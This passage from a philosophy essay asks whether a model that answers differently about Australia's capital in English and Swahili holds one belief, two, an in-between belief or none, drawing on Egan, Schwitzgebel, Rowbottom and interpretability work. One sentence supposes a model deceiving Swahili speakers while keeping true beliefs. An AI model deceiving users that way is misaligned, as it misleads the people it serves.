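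The last row also matters. If A judged the Swahili sentence about Canberra true, its Swahili answers would conflict with each other, and we could no longer speak of a single Swahili belief. The main division would be between recalling a fact and recognising it, rather than between languages. This is a real possibility, since models often recognise answers that they fail to produce.

The table also leaves out the 30 Swahili answers of "Canberra". Elga and Rayo prefer to put degrees of belief in the rows instead of simple statements. If we could treat Model A's answer rates as degrees of belief, then when asked in Swahili, A would be only a little more confident that the capital is Sydney than that it is not. That assumption is doubtful, since changing the temperature changes the rates, but even if we grant it, the Swahili belief is weak. Model B doesn't seem to have a conflicting belief, since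 its most common Swahili answer is still Canberra. At most, it has a weaker version of its English belief.

### What the view predicts

After seeing A's answers, anyone can list a belief for each language that matches them. The view that A has separate beliefs is worth holding only if it also helps us predict things we have not yet observed.

One sign of separate beliefs would be stable answers within each language. If A believes in Swahili that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it should keep giving that answer when someone rewords the question in Swahili or asks about the capital in passing. Its English answer, Canberra, should be just as stable. If a model gave a different wrong answer each time, it would be hard to say that it had any belief about the capital, so we should measure whether wrong answers are stable.

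We would also expect A to reason from its Swahili belief in Swahili. Suppose that developers train A on a few Swahili sentences about an invented charity, which say only that its head office is in the capital of Australia. If someone then asks in Swahili which city the head office is in, A should say Sydney. Because the charity is invented, A can't already have linked it to a city. Asking in Swahili where the Australian parliament meets would be a weaker test, since A might have learned that answer without working it out from which city is the capital.

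Suppose someone asks A in English where the charity's head office is. If the two bodies of belief are separate, A should not be able to work out the answer, because it learned about the charity in Swahili and has its belief about Canberra in English. Kripke described the same limit in Pierre. Suppose Pierre believes in French that if New York is pretty then London is too, and believes in English that London is not pretty. It follows that New York is not pretty, but Pierre can't draw this conclusion while he takes London and Londres to be different cities. If A reliably answered "Canberra" about the charity in English, it would be combining information from both languages, which would weaken the case for separate beliefs.

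The last prediction is that if developers corrected a false belief of A's in English, the same false belief would survive in Swahili. This prediction rests on Egan's argument that new evidence normally changes some fragments and leaves others alone. If every fragment absorbed all the evidence, the fragments would gradually become alike, and it would be hard to explain how anyone becomes fragmented.

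To test this, researchers have to change the model's weights, as they do in knowledge-editing experiments. If they only told A the right answer in English and then asked in Swahili during the same conversation, A could copy the answer from earlier in the conversation. If a correction made to the weights in one language reliably changed the answers in the other, that would be strong evidence against separate beliefs. If the correction did not spread, that would be weaker evidence for separate beliefs, because the edit might have changed only how the model retrieves a shared fact when asked in English.

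### Norby's objection

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that talk of fragments explains nothing. His example is a man called Magellan who, like Lewis, has inconsistent beliefs about the streets of his town. According to the fragmentation view, each belief guides Magellan only when the fragment that contains it is active. Norby objects that if "active" means only that the fragment's beliefs are guiding behaviour, the explanation is empty. It amounts to saying that when Magellan is disposed to act as though something is true, he is disposed to act as though it is true.

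The account of model A risks being circular in the same way. On this account, A answers "Sydney" in Swahili because its Swahili fragment is active, but we know that the fragment is active only because A answers "Sydney". We could avoid the circle by discovering the actual conditions that activate each belief. But then, Norby says, those conditions are the whole explanation, and we no longer need the fragments.

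A defender might fall back on a weaker claim, that someone who believes a thing will act as though it is true in at least some circumstances. Norby replies that this is also true of states other than belief. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold, but you let it pass to keep the conversation moving. In that conversation, you act as though the tooth is gold without believing it. Language models can meet the condition just as easily. A model that writes a story in which Sydney is the capital of Australia will keep to that premise until the story ends, but we wouldn't conclude that it has a separate belief for stories.

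Fragments could also multiply without limit. If every change in A's answers calls for another fragment, A could have one belief for Swahili, a second for very formal Swahili and a third for Swahili with a spelling mistake. No behaviour could then count against the theory. Elga and Rayo recognise this danger in their own account. They want the conditions in the table to be narrow enough to capture as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, but broad enough to keep the table reasonably systematic.

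Egan agrees that something must limit the number of fragments. He thinks there must be some way a subject could behave that would make it wrong to explain its actions by beliefs at all. He describes two possible sources of limits. Bendana and Mandelbaum, in the same volume, tie fragments to how a mind stores and organises its representations, while Elga and Rayo rely on general standards for interpreting an agent well. Egan doesn't choose between them, and calls the question urgent.

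Sorting A's answers by the language of the question meets Elga and Rayo's standard fairly well. If the answers to thousands of questions divided in the same way between English and Swahili, a short table would summarise much of A's behaviour. Sorting by language would also avoid Norby's circle, because we can tell what language a question is in before the model answers, so a prediction about what A will say in Swahili can turn out to be false.

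This does not answer Norby's other point, that once we know the conditions we can drop the fragments. If all we know is that A tends to answer "Sydney" in Swahili, I see no objection to this, because calling that tendency a Swahili belief adds nothing. The word "belief" starts to add something if the model's answers, its reasoning and the effects of corrections all change at the same boundary between languages. Someone who knew only about the answers would then have a reason to expect the reasoning and the effects of corrections to change there too.

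### Is the boundary really the language?

Rewording a question within one language can also change a model's answers, so a defender of this view needs a reason to assign separate beliefs to languages but not to wordings. Kripke's puzzle doesn't supply one, because it can arise entirely in English. His character Peter hears of a famous pianist called Paderewski and agrees that Paderewski had musical talent. Later he hears of a Polish prime minister, also called Paderewski. Peter doubts that politicians are musical, so he assumes this is a different man and denies that the prime minister had musical talent. The pianist and the prime minister were the same person. It is just as hard to report what Peter believes, even though he uses only one language and one name.

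Whether a language marks a real boundary in a model depends on how much its answers vary inside that language. Suppose that researchers ask A about the capital in five different Swahili phrasings, a hundred times each, and count the answers of "Canberra". Here are two invented results:

| Swahili phrasing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 30 | 28 | 33 | 27 | 32 | 30 |
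| Second result | 5 | 60 | 20 | 45 | 20 | 30 |

The two results have the same average. In the first, the differences between phrasings are small enough to be due to chance, and every phrasing scores far below A's 95 in English, so it would be reasonable to treat Swahili as a single condition in A's access table. In the second, the wording matters so much that "what A believes in Swahili" is an average of several different dispositions. We would have to explain why phrasing 2 works so much better than phrasing 1, and the explanation might have little to do with the language as a whole.

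English would need the same check. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found no significant difference between two styles of phrasing, which is encouraging but doesn't show how much wording matters in Swahili.

Mixed sentences could also help. Suppose researchers keep the question in Swahili but replace *mji mkuu* with the English word "capital". If A then answered "Canberra" nearly every time, its earlier mistake would seem to come from misunderstanding that one phrase, and we would not need to suppose that A has a separate set of Swahili beliefs. If A still answered "Sydney", that explanation would be much less likely.

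### One store used in different ways

Norby draws on research on human memory to explain cases like Magellan's differently. Whether people retrieve a memory depends partly on the cues they get, and different cues can trigger different memories even if the same memory system stores both. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of facts about octopuses but not of facts about spiders, although both belong to a system for knowledge about animals. So the fact that someone uses two beliefs at different times doesn't show that the mind keeps them in separate compartments.

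Applied to model A, this is the one-belief view again, and the Swahili question is a poor cue for the fact about Canberra. The access table is compatible with this, because Elga and Rayo designed it to be neutral about mechanism. They compare the agent to a bookseller. A customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the seller takes it from a warehouse or prints it on the spot. The table records what information A can use in Swahili, but not whether A has stored that information separately for Swahili, shares it between Swahili and English, or works it out on demand.

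Theories of belief differ on how much this matters. For a representationalist, if the only relevant representation is a shared one about Canberra, A has no Swahili belief that Sydney is the capital, however often it gives that answer. But if A consistently answered and reasoned in Swahili as though Sydney were the capital, a dispositionalist or an interpretationist could ascribe a Swahili belief to it even if all its answers came from one store.

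They would still face Kripke's question about Pierre, which is whether he believes that London is pretty. Kripke warned that we can describe Pierre's situation completely in other terms without answering it. For example, we can say that Pierre believes that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and the city he calls "London" is not. Similarly, we could fill in every row of an access table correctly without settling whether A believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

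By Stalnaker's definition, model A believes that the capital is Canberra, because one of its belief states entails it, and by the same reasoning A also believes that the capital is Sydney. Elga and Rayo find this kind of rule tempting but don't endorse it, because they think the relation between an access table and a belief is too messy for any simple principle. Their rough guide is to ascribe a belief if the table predicts enough of the behaviour and reactions that people ordinarily associate with it. Model A has many of the right dispositions in English but lacks many of them in Swahili, and Elga and Rayo don't specify how many are enough.

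## The view that the model neither believes nor fails to believe

There may be no exact number of dispositions that is enough for belief. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Schwitzgebel argues that belief has borderline cases, which he calls in-between, just as tallness does. A man who is five feet eleven is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again will not settle the matter. Similarly, if model A is an in-between believer that Canberra is the capital, the question of whether it believes this has no yes-or-no answer, however much we learn about the model.

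### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, starts from stereotypes, by which he means the clusters of properties that people tend to associate with things. Tigers are stereotypically striped and four-legged, but a tiger with three legs is still a tiger. Some stereotypes consist of dispositions. A hot-tempered person responds angrily to small provocations and is slow to cool off after a fight, and being hot-tempered is nothing more than fitting this pattern. Schwitzgebel thinks the same is true of believing something, such as that there is beer in the fridge. He sorts the relevant dispositions into three kinds:

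- Behavioural: saying that there is beer in the fridge, or going there to get one.
- Phenomenal (having certain conscious experiences): feeling surprised if the beer is gone.
- Cognitive: drawing conclusions, such as that there is beer in the house.

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. The more of these dispositions someone has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more appropriate it is to say that she believes it. How many we require depends on why we are asking. Schwitzgebel imagines a child who has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether they were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we want to predict her score in a quiz on dates, we can say she believes it. In another context we might not, even though her state of mind would be the same.

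Some failures don't count against a belief, such as a stingy man's failure to mention beer he believes he has. Poor Swahili could excuse model A's answer "Sydney" in the same way, but Schwitzgebel offers no strict rule for what to excuse. He considers how wide the range of exceptions is and how much they matter to us. A's failures occur only in Swahili, which may seem a narrow range to an English speaker but covers every question that a Swahili speaker asks.

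### People who are in between

When he wrote the 2002 paper, Schwitzgebel was forgetting the telephone number of his last apartment in Berkeley. At first he could recite it easily. Later he could recall it with some effort, then only with a prompt, and he expected that eventually he could only pick it out from a list. It would be odd to name a day on which he stopped believing this was his old number.

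In other cases, people's conduct contradicts what they sincerely say. Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues with conviction that all races are equally intelligent. Yet the black students in her classes never look bright to her, and she is more surprised when one of them makes a good comment than when other students do. He also describes Ben, who reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but drives towards it as usual on each of the next two days.

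Schwitzgebel compares Juliet to his computer, which is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. He can tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that it is stable, but he should tell a friend who wants to print her dissertation that it isn't. The most careful answer is to explain when it crashes. Similarly, we can explain when Juliet thinks and acts like someone who believes in racial equality and when she doesn't.

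On the separate-belief view, we might instead say that Juliet has both beliefs. Schwitzgebel thinks this only adds confusion, because the dispositions that go with believing something conflict with those that go with believing the opposite, so nobody can fit both stereotypes well at once. In the 2002 paper, he also suggests that Kripke's Pierre may be in between believing and not believing that London is ugly, because Pierre only partly fits the stereotype of someone who believes it.

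### What Schwitzgebel says about language models

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel sets out superficialism, the view that whether someone believes something depends on how she is disposed to act, feel and reason, not on the underlying mechanism. He imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who both find plaid dungarees hideous. They have the same dispositions, but Jordan's mind works so differently that a strict theorist says Jordan merely "schmelieves" that they are hideous. We would soon want a word for what the friends share, and Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" already is that word, or should be.

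So a language model's unusual architecture doesn't rule out belief. A lack of conscious experience is a bigger obstacle. Schwitzgebel argues that a being without any phenomenal dispositions could at best be an in-between believer. If A is not conscious, then it is at best in between even about Canberra in English. Since the same is true of everything else A might believe, this doesn't help us compare what it believes in English with what it believes in Swahili.

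For practical purposes, Schwitzgebel introduces the term "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. Roughly, a language model believes* a claim if:

- it consistently states the claim, or something similar in content, when someone asks about it directly;
- it often does so when the claim is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies the claim, professes ignorance of it or denies what obviously follows from it;
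- it commonly draws the conclusions that follow from the claim and its other beliefs*, where these matter to what it is about to write;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against the claim.

Although the conditions don't mention languages, a model that states a claim consistently should presumably do so in any language it understands, so A's Swahili answers count against its believing* that Canberra is the capital. Schwitzgebel deliberately keeps the conditions imprecise, and asks only that an ascription be good enough for the purpose at hand.

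When he wrote the paper in March 2025, he thought that language models generally did not meet these conditions. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted along the row and concluded that the answer was cobalt. But he found models very stable on common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Newer models are probably stable on many more facts. His examples were all in English, though, and a model that is stable on a fact in English may not be stable on it in Swahili.

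### A table of dispositions for model A

Leaving consciousness aside, we can list dispositions for model A and test each one in both languages. The first row of this table repeats the earlier counts, and the other figures are also invented. Each figure is out of a hundred attempts.

| Disposition | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital | 95 | 30 |
| Gives "C" when asked for the first letter of the capital's name | 93 | 28 |
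| Objects when someone mentions in passing that Sydney is the capital | 90 | 70 |
| After a wrong answer, accepts the correction "No, it's Canberra" | 99 | 96 |
| After answering "Canberra", rejects the correction "No, it's Melbourne" | 92 | 35 |

The second row is a multi-step question because A has to identify the city before it can find the letter. The last row tests whether A accepts false corrections as well as the true ones in the row above. In Swahili it usually does, so accepting true corrections in that language means little.

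In English, A fits the stereotype of a believer very well, apart from conscious experience. In Swahili, it fits only in part. It seldom produces the right answer or reasons from it, and it gives up the answer easily, but it usually objects when someone else names Sydney.

"Model A believes it in English" is shorthand for this pattern and does not imply that the model contains an English belief separate from a Swahili one. Two people could describe A's beliefs differently without disagreeing about the model. Someone writing an English travel guide with A's help could reasonably say that A believes Canberra is the capital, while someone working on the Swahili edition could reasonably say that it doesn't.

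We might learn more about A by adding rows, since five tests don't cover all its dispositions. But once we know all of them, there is nothing left to discover about what A really believes. Schwitzgebel says of his human cases that at this point "the case is closed".

### Could degrees of belief do the same work?

People can be more or less confident of something. Philosophers often represent this confidence with a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true), called a degree of belief or a credence. Perhaps A is just moderately confident that the capital is Canberra.

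Suppose that A has a single credence and answers "Canberra" with that probability, which is a generous assumption given the effect of temperature. With a hundred questions in each language, the credence that fits best is the average, (0.95 + 0.30)/2 = 0.625. We would then expect about 62 or 63 correct answers in each language, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 4.8.

The actual counts, 95 and 30, are each nearly seven standard deviations away, in opposite directions. A single credence therefore can't describe A.

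Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about Ellen, who studied Spanish at school. She agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but she correctly treats *anarquista* as masculine when talking about a man. She would confidently assert the rule in some situations and confidently deny it in others, so it would be wrong to say that she is 60 per cent sure of it.

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, replies that degrees of belief depend on background information. The same person can have a degree of belief of 0 against one background and 1 against another. In-between belief might then be a degree of belief that is highly sensitive to context. For model A, we could write:

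D(Canberra | the question is in English) = 0.95

D(Canberra | the question is in Swahili) = 0.30

A always has both of these conditional degrees of belief, and the language of the question determines which one is active. This fits the counts, so the failure of a single credence to fit them does not refute Rowbottom. But we chose the two numbers to match the counts, and could have done the same for any other pair of results.

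Rowbottom's later paper *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* (2016) describes two ways the active degree of belief can change. New information can change it, as when a knock makes Rowbottom confident that someone is outside his office. Something like a change of mood can also change it. Antonio, a character of Schwitzgebel's, is sure that God exists when he is filled with wonder, but not when he is irritated. The language of a question is no evidence about Australia, so A's case seems closer to Antonio's. Rowbottom can accept this because he allows for irrational shifts.

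Schwitzgebel objects that an account of shifting beliefs leaves out a person's overall attitude. He asks what Juliet believes about race while she is mowing the lawn and thinking of something else. Rowbottom answers that her degree of belief may change only when something specific triggers it, and that we usually need to know what people believe only in a limited range of situations. This seems a fair answer for model A as well, since if we know what the model will do in English and in Swahili, it is hard to see what an overall attitude would add.

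The rest of the table is harder for Rowbottom's account to fit. In Swahili, A answers "Sydney" 55 times in a hundred, so its degree of belief that the capital is not Sydney should be about 0.45. Yet it objects 70 times in a hundred when someone else says Sydney is the capital. Rowbottom could add another condition with its own number, such as someone having just mentioned Sydney. But if every row needs its own number, the degrees of belief only repeat the table. Rowbottom also accepts that degrees of belief may themselves be dispositions, which leaves little difference between the two accounts. His version would be more useful if one number for each language predicted several rows.

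Rowbottom also objects to Schwitzgebel's account. He imagines a prankster who is sure that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. The prankster skates warily but warns nobody, because he would love to see someone fall through. The prankster lacks several of the usual dispositions but plainly has the belief. Schwitzgebel can answer by treating the prankster's malice as an excuse. Rowbottom's other objection is that we can't measure what proportion of the dispositions someone has if there is no definite number of them. The table for model A has this problem, since A would look more like a believer if we added ten English tasks and less like one if we added ten Swahili tasks. Schwitzgebel lets whoever ascribes the belief judge how much each disposition matters, so averaging the table into a single score would be a mistake.

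### Could stored representations explain more?

Representationalists object that a table of dispositions describes a pattern without explaining it. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's cases have different causes. Someone who can recall an old friend's name only when prompted has stored it but has trouble accessing it. Antonio has two conflicting beliefs about God, and his circumstances determine which one guides him. Ben may have the new belief about the bridge but fail to access it when he is tired, so habit takes over. Moore and Botterill draw on a distinction between failures of storage and failures of access from fellow representationalists Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum.

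The results in Model A's table could also have several causes, such as an access failure, two competing stored answers, or guessing in Swahili. Calling A an in-between believer doesn't distinguish between these causes, but a developer trying to repair the model would need to.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a scientific theory of belief has to describe the structures that underlie it. Such structures can explain, for example, why people told to pick out the clubs and spades are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. Both groups are looking for the same cards, so the difference seems to come from how they represent the task. A dispositionalist can say that the second group is disposed to sort slowly, but that only restates the result. The English and Swahili questions about Australia are also the same question in different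 forms, so a representationalist would look for the cause of A's different answers in how A represents the two versions.

Moore and Botterill go further and deny that most beliefs have characteristic dispositions, because what people do also depends on their other beliefs and desires. Socrates, for example, knew that his cup contained hemlock and drank from it anyway. Another of their examples is the belief that Norway's capital used to be called Christiania, which disposes people to do little more than say so when asked, and then only if they want to be informative. They call this a "quiz-game version" of dispositionalism.

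The table for A includes more than quiz answers, but their point about other states of mind still applies. Whether A objects to a false claim depends partly on how agreeable its developers have trained it to be. If it is more deferential in Swahili, it may let a mistake pass even when it has the right answer. Schwitzgebel could excuse the silence, but he would need some evidence that deference was the cause. One test would be to make obviously false claims in Swahili, such as that Nairobi is in Tanzania, and see whether A lets them pass even though it reliably states the correct facts in that language.

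Representationalists can accept the in-between verdict. Moore and Botterill say that a representation may operate only in certain circumstances, so a person can definitely have the representation even when it is vague whether they believe what it represents. Schwitzgebel agrees that representationalism allows in-between cases. One could therefore consistently call A an in-between believer and also look for a stored fact about Canberra in its weights.

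### What the view gives up

Even a complete table for Canberra would not show which of A's other answers change between English and Swahili. The in-between view fits equally well whether A gets every other capital right in Swahili or gets them all wrong. It also doesn't predict whether a correction made in English would carry over to Swahili. The one-belief view would lead us to expect that it would, while the separate-belief view would not. Schwitzgebel says that talk of belief is useful because people who have some of the dispositions in a stereotype tend to have the others. But this generalisation is about people, and researchers would have to find out whether it holds for a language model, within one language or across several.

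Schwitzgebel has replied in several ways to the charge that his account leaves too much unexplained. In the 2002 paper, he says it is meant to supplement representational theories, not replace them. It is a guide to when to ascribe a belief, and scientists can then investigate why someone fits the stereotype only in part.

Schwitzgebel has also argued that it is too early to commit to a deeper account of belief, because cognitive scientists disagree too much about how the mind is built. In a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, he wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if they found a structure present in exactly those people who believe a particular thing. More recently, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he accuses representationalists of treating "a cartoon sketch of the mind" as real. This argument from our ignorance of how the mind is built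 is weaker for language models than for people. Researchers with access to a model's weights can read all of them, change some and ask the same question again, which nobody can do with a brain.

In the superficialism paper, Schwitzgebel gives a reply that doesn't depend on ignorance of the underlying structure. He argues that we care what people believe because we care what they will do, feel and infer. If scientists discovered the brain structure behind extraversion, being an extravert would still consist in acting and reacting as extraverts do, and he thinks belief is the same. This seems hard to reconcile with his earlier promise to give up dispositionalism if someone found the right structure. On the later view, finding a single stored fact about Canberra in model A might explain all its answers, but it would not show that the model believed the capital was Canberra when it answered "Sydney".

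## The view that there is no belief to find

The three views so far all assume that a language model can believe something, or at least half believe it. A sceptic denies this. A model learns from text by millions of people who disagree with one another, and it learns to continue whatever any of them might have written. On this view, it reproduces their beliefs and has none of its own. Model A therefore doesn't contradict itself when it answers "Canberra" in English and "Sydney" in Swahili, just as a library doesn't contradict itself when two of its books disagree.

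### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

The idea goes back to *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), in which Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by a committee. A third of the authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author, who writes only what they believe.

Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each a string of ten statements, and trained a small language model on them without author labels. Of the new articles he sampled from the model, about 31 per cent fitted the first group's beliefs, 33 per cent the second group's, and 36 per cent only the third group's, which is close to the mix in the encyclopedia. A simple classifier could also identify the type of author from the model's hidden state at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy.

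That is probably about as accurate as any classifier could be. Suppose that the two sets of statements are the same size and don't overlap, and that each token is one statement. An author in the third group then draws each statement from either set with equal chance. If the first k statements all come from the first set, the probability that the author belongs to the first group is

1 / (1 + 2^(−k)),

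which is 2/3 after one statement and 32/33 after five. An ideal classifier would go wrong only when an author in the third group happened to draw all five statements from the same set. This happens to one such author in 16, or one author in 48 overall, so the classifier would be right 98 per cent of the time.

The model had no single view of its toy world, but it had learned to infer from a few statements which view to continue. Andreas could also steer it by starting it from the average hidden state of the first group's articles, after which it wrote as a member of that group 89 per cent of the time. He concluded that the model as a whole was not an agent with something to communicate. In a footnote, he added that if a model's training text comes from people with incompatible beliefs, we should not expect the model as a whole to have a belief about anything, and that the beliefs belong to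 the authors it imitates in a given context.

One of his examples from a real model, a version of GPT-3, is harder to interpret. In a story about a bowling ball and a leaf falling in a vacuum, the model had a physicist called Pat correctly predict that they would fall at the same rate. When the story said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, Pat predicted that the ball would land first. But the model then added that Pat was wrong and gave the right answer, so it kept Pat's mistake separate from the facts. A sceptic has to say that the correction expresses the belief of an imagined narrator, and that the model itself has none.

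### Which author answers in Swahili?

The language of a text is good evidence about who wrote it, so a Swahili question might lead model A to answer as a different kind of author. But people who write in Swahili don't generally think that Sydney is the capital of Australia. This explanation therefore requires either that A's Swahili training text contains the mistake unusually often or that A associates Swahili questions with badly informed writers. Researchers with access to the training text could check the first possibility by counting. They could test the second by presenting the same Swahili question as part of a geography textbook. If A then answered "Canberra" nearly every time, the kind of author A infers would matter more than the language.

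The sceptic's view also predicts how A will behave later in a conversation. Each of the hundred Swahili questions started a new conversation, so each could have led A to write as a different author. Whether A answers "Canberra" or "Sydney", it should then go on as someone who believes that answer. If A instead has a settled Swahili belief in Sydney, its 30 answers of "Canberra" are slips, and we would expect it to return to Sydney when later questions depend on the capital. This test is imperfect because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, whatever the reason.

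### The pages of a book

Josh Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has compared a model to a book in which page five says that the best food is pizza and page 17 says that it is pasta. He thinks it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* quotes these remarks from MIT Technology Review and traces them to experiments in which Claude, Anthropic's model, used one mechanism to recall that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true.

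The research behind this is probably *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), an Anthropic paper by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, including Batson. It introduces a method for explaining attention, the process by which a model moves information from one position in a text to another. It isn't surprising that the two tasks would work differently, because to recall the colour the model has to get from "banana" to "yellow", whereas to judge the statement it only has to compare two words it already has.

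The Decoder adds that the two mechanisms are not connected, a claim that is not in the MIT Technology Review article. This would be a much stronger finding than that the mechanisms differ, because different mechanisms can still draw on the same stored fact, much as people recall a name in one way and recognise it in another. If the two share nothing, one could produce a correct answer about bananas while the other produced a wrong one, and Batson's comparison would be apt. The finding would still concern two tasks rather than two languages.

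The comparison is also limited because a book's text is fixed, while a model can answer new questions. We can ask a model as many questions as we like and check how consistent its answers are, so whether it resembles a book is partly an empirical question.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose a way to find out. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't transfer well. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't collect the money and may not care about it. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter a model's hidden states. Herrmann and Levinstein give four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

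- Accuracy: what researchers decode from the representation is mostly true, on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs are roughly consistent, extend to combinations of statements, and don't change when someone rephrases a statement without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
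- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine what it writes.

Herrmann and Levinstein think it would probably not be useful to say that a model has beliefs if nothing in it meets these conditions. No condition is enough by itself. In earlier work, they re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to separate true statements from false ones. The probes seemed accurate, but the test statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had been tracking something that only correlated with truth in the original statements.

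The conditions apply to something inside the model, so we can't check them from model A's answers alone. Suppose researchers find a candidate, a pattern in A's hidden states that marks statements as true or false, and test it on "Canberra is the capital of Australia" in each language. If the pattern marks the sentence true in English and false in Swahili, it fails coherence on this point, because the two sentences have the same meaning. If it marks both true, it is coherent but doesn't determine A's usual answer in Swahili, so it fails the condition of use there. Language divergence therefore threatens either coherence or use. A model trying to deceive Swahili speakers would be an exception. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a deceiver also does better with true beliefs, although it uses them to produce different statements.

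Divergence is less of a threat to accuracy. One wrong capital hardly matters, but thousands of wrong answers in Swahili would if A's Swahili were good enough for us to expect better, and a test in English would miss them all. Herrmann and Levinstein apply uniformity to subjects, but it seems natural to extend it to languages. A's answers are weak evidence about uniformity, because the model could mark truth the same way in both languages and still mark this one sentence differently. The evidence for uniformity is mixed even within English. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a study by Marks and Tegmark in which the pattern that separated true from false seemed to differ between plain statements about cities and negated ones.

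Someone who thinks A has language-indexed beliefs could apply the four conditions to each language separately, and A might then meet them in both. But one of Herrmann and Levinstein's three reasons for requiring coherence is that it lets us understand a model as viewing the world in roughly one way, and we could not understand A that way.

### Should a model be coherent at all?

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) asks whether we should criticise a model for containing contradictions, given that we don't criticise a library for this. It argues that a model trained only to predict text generally has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. The argument starts from the idea that a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Imagination is different, since someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes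 no mistake if he isn't one. An internal state in such a model does its job if it improves the predictions, even if it is false, and a false but simple picture of the world might sometimes improve them more than a true one.

Most models that people talk to have had further training in which human raters reward some answers over others. If the raters reward true answers, truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for. Hofweber and colleagues think those states can then be beliefs, though they admit that raters can only reward what they take to be true.

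Their argument has an odd consequence if model A's developers did nearly all of this further training in English. One could then argue that the states behind A's English answers aim at truth, while those behind its Swahili answers still aim only at predicting Swahili text, so A has beliefs in English but none in Swahili. Hofweber and colleagues don't discuss such a case, and this extension of their argument would fail if the same internal states produced the answers in both languages.

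They make the same distinction for norms of coherence, such as the rule against believing both a statement and its negation. People should obey this rule because they are trying to represent the world, which contains no contradictions. The internet contains many, so the rule doesn't generally apply to a model that is only supposed to predict internet text, though it does apply to a model that developers have trained to be truthful.

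To extend this to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a proposition p from its output probabilities:

cr(p) = (probability of assent) / (probability of assent + probability of dissent),

where the model responds to the question "Is it the case that p?" Assent includes "yes", "indeed" and so on, and evasive answers count as neither. Suppose that when someone asks A in English whether Canberra is the capital, it assents with probability 0.81, dissents with probability 0.09 and otherwise evades the question. Its credence is 0.81/0.90 = 0.9. In Swahili, suppose that the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.45, which gives 0.30/0.75 = 0.4. The definition is supposed to give one credence for each proposition, but here it gives two, because someone has to put the question in some language.

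If the norms of coherence apply to A, this is a fault, and an argument that Hofweber and colleagues take from the philosopher James Joyce can show why. They measure inaccuracy by squaring the distance between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding up the results. We can treat A's two credences as separate entries and compare them with their average:

| Credences in English and Swahili | Inaccuracy if Canberra is the capital | Inaccuracy if it is not |
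|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.37 | 0.81 + 0.16 = 0.97 |
| 0.65 and 0.65 | 2 × 0.1225 = 0.245 | 2 × 0.4225 = 0.845 |

The single credence does better whatever the capital is, so anyone who wants to be accurate has a reason not to have a different credence in each language, even without knowing which one is closer to the truth. A would do better still to use its English credence in both languages, but choosing that one requires knowing that it is more reliable.

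In practice, it is hard to tell whether a model that contradicts itself is being irrational or only reproducing contradictions in its training text, as its earlier training required. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models on artificial text with a known amount of contradiction. They report early results in which a model's probabilities tracked that amount, and take this largely as a sign that norms of rationality have some effect on models. The result seems to fit the sceptic's view at least as well, since Andreas's model also reproduced the disagreements in its encyclopedia.

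### One number behind sixteen answers

If a model only imitates many authors, there is no obvious reason why its answers to separate questions should fit a single degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder's study of September 2026 tested whether they do. It covered nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and three kinds of problem: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would give the higher average result. Each kind had 500 cases, and each case had 16 prompts, of which three asked how likely something was and 13 asked for a decision.

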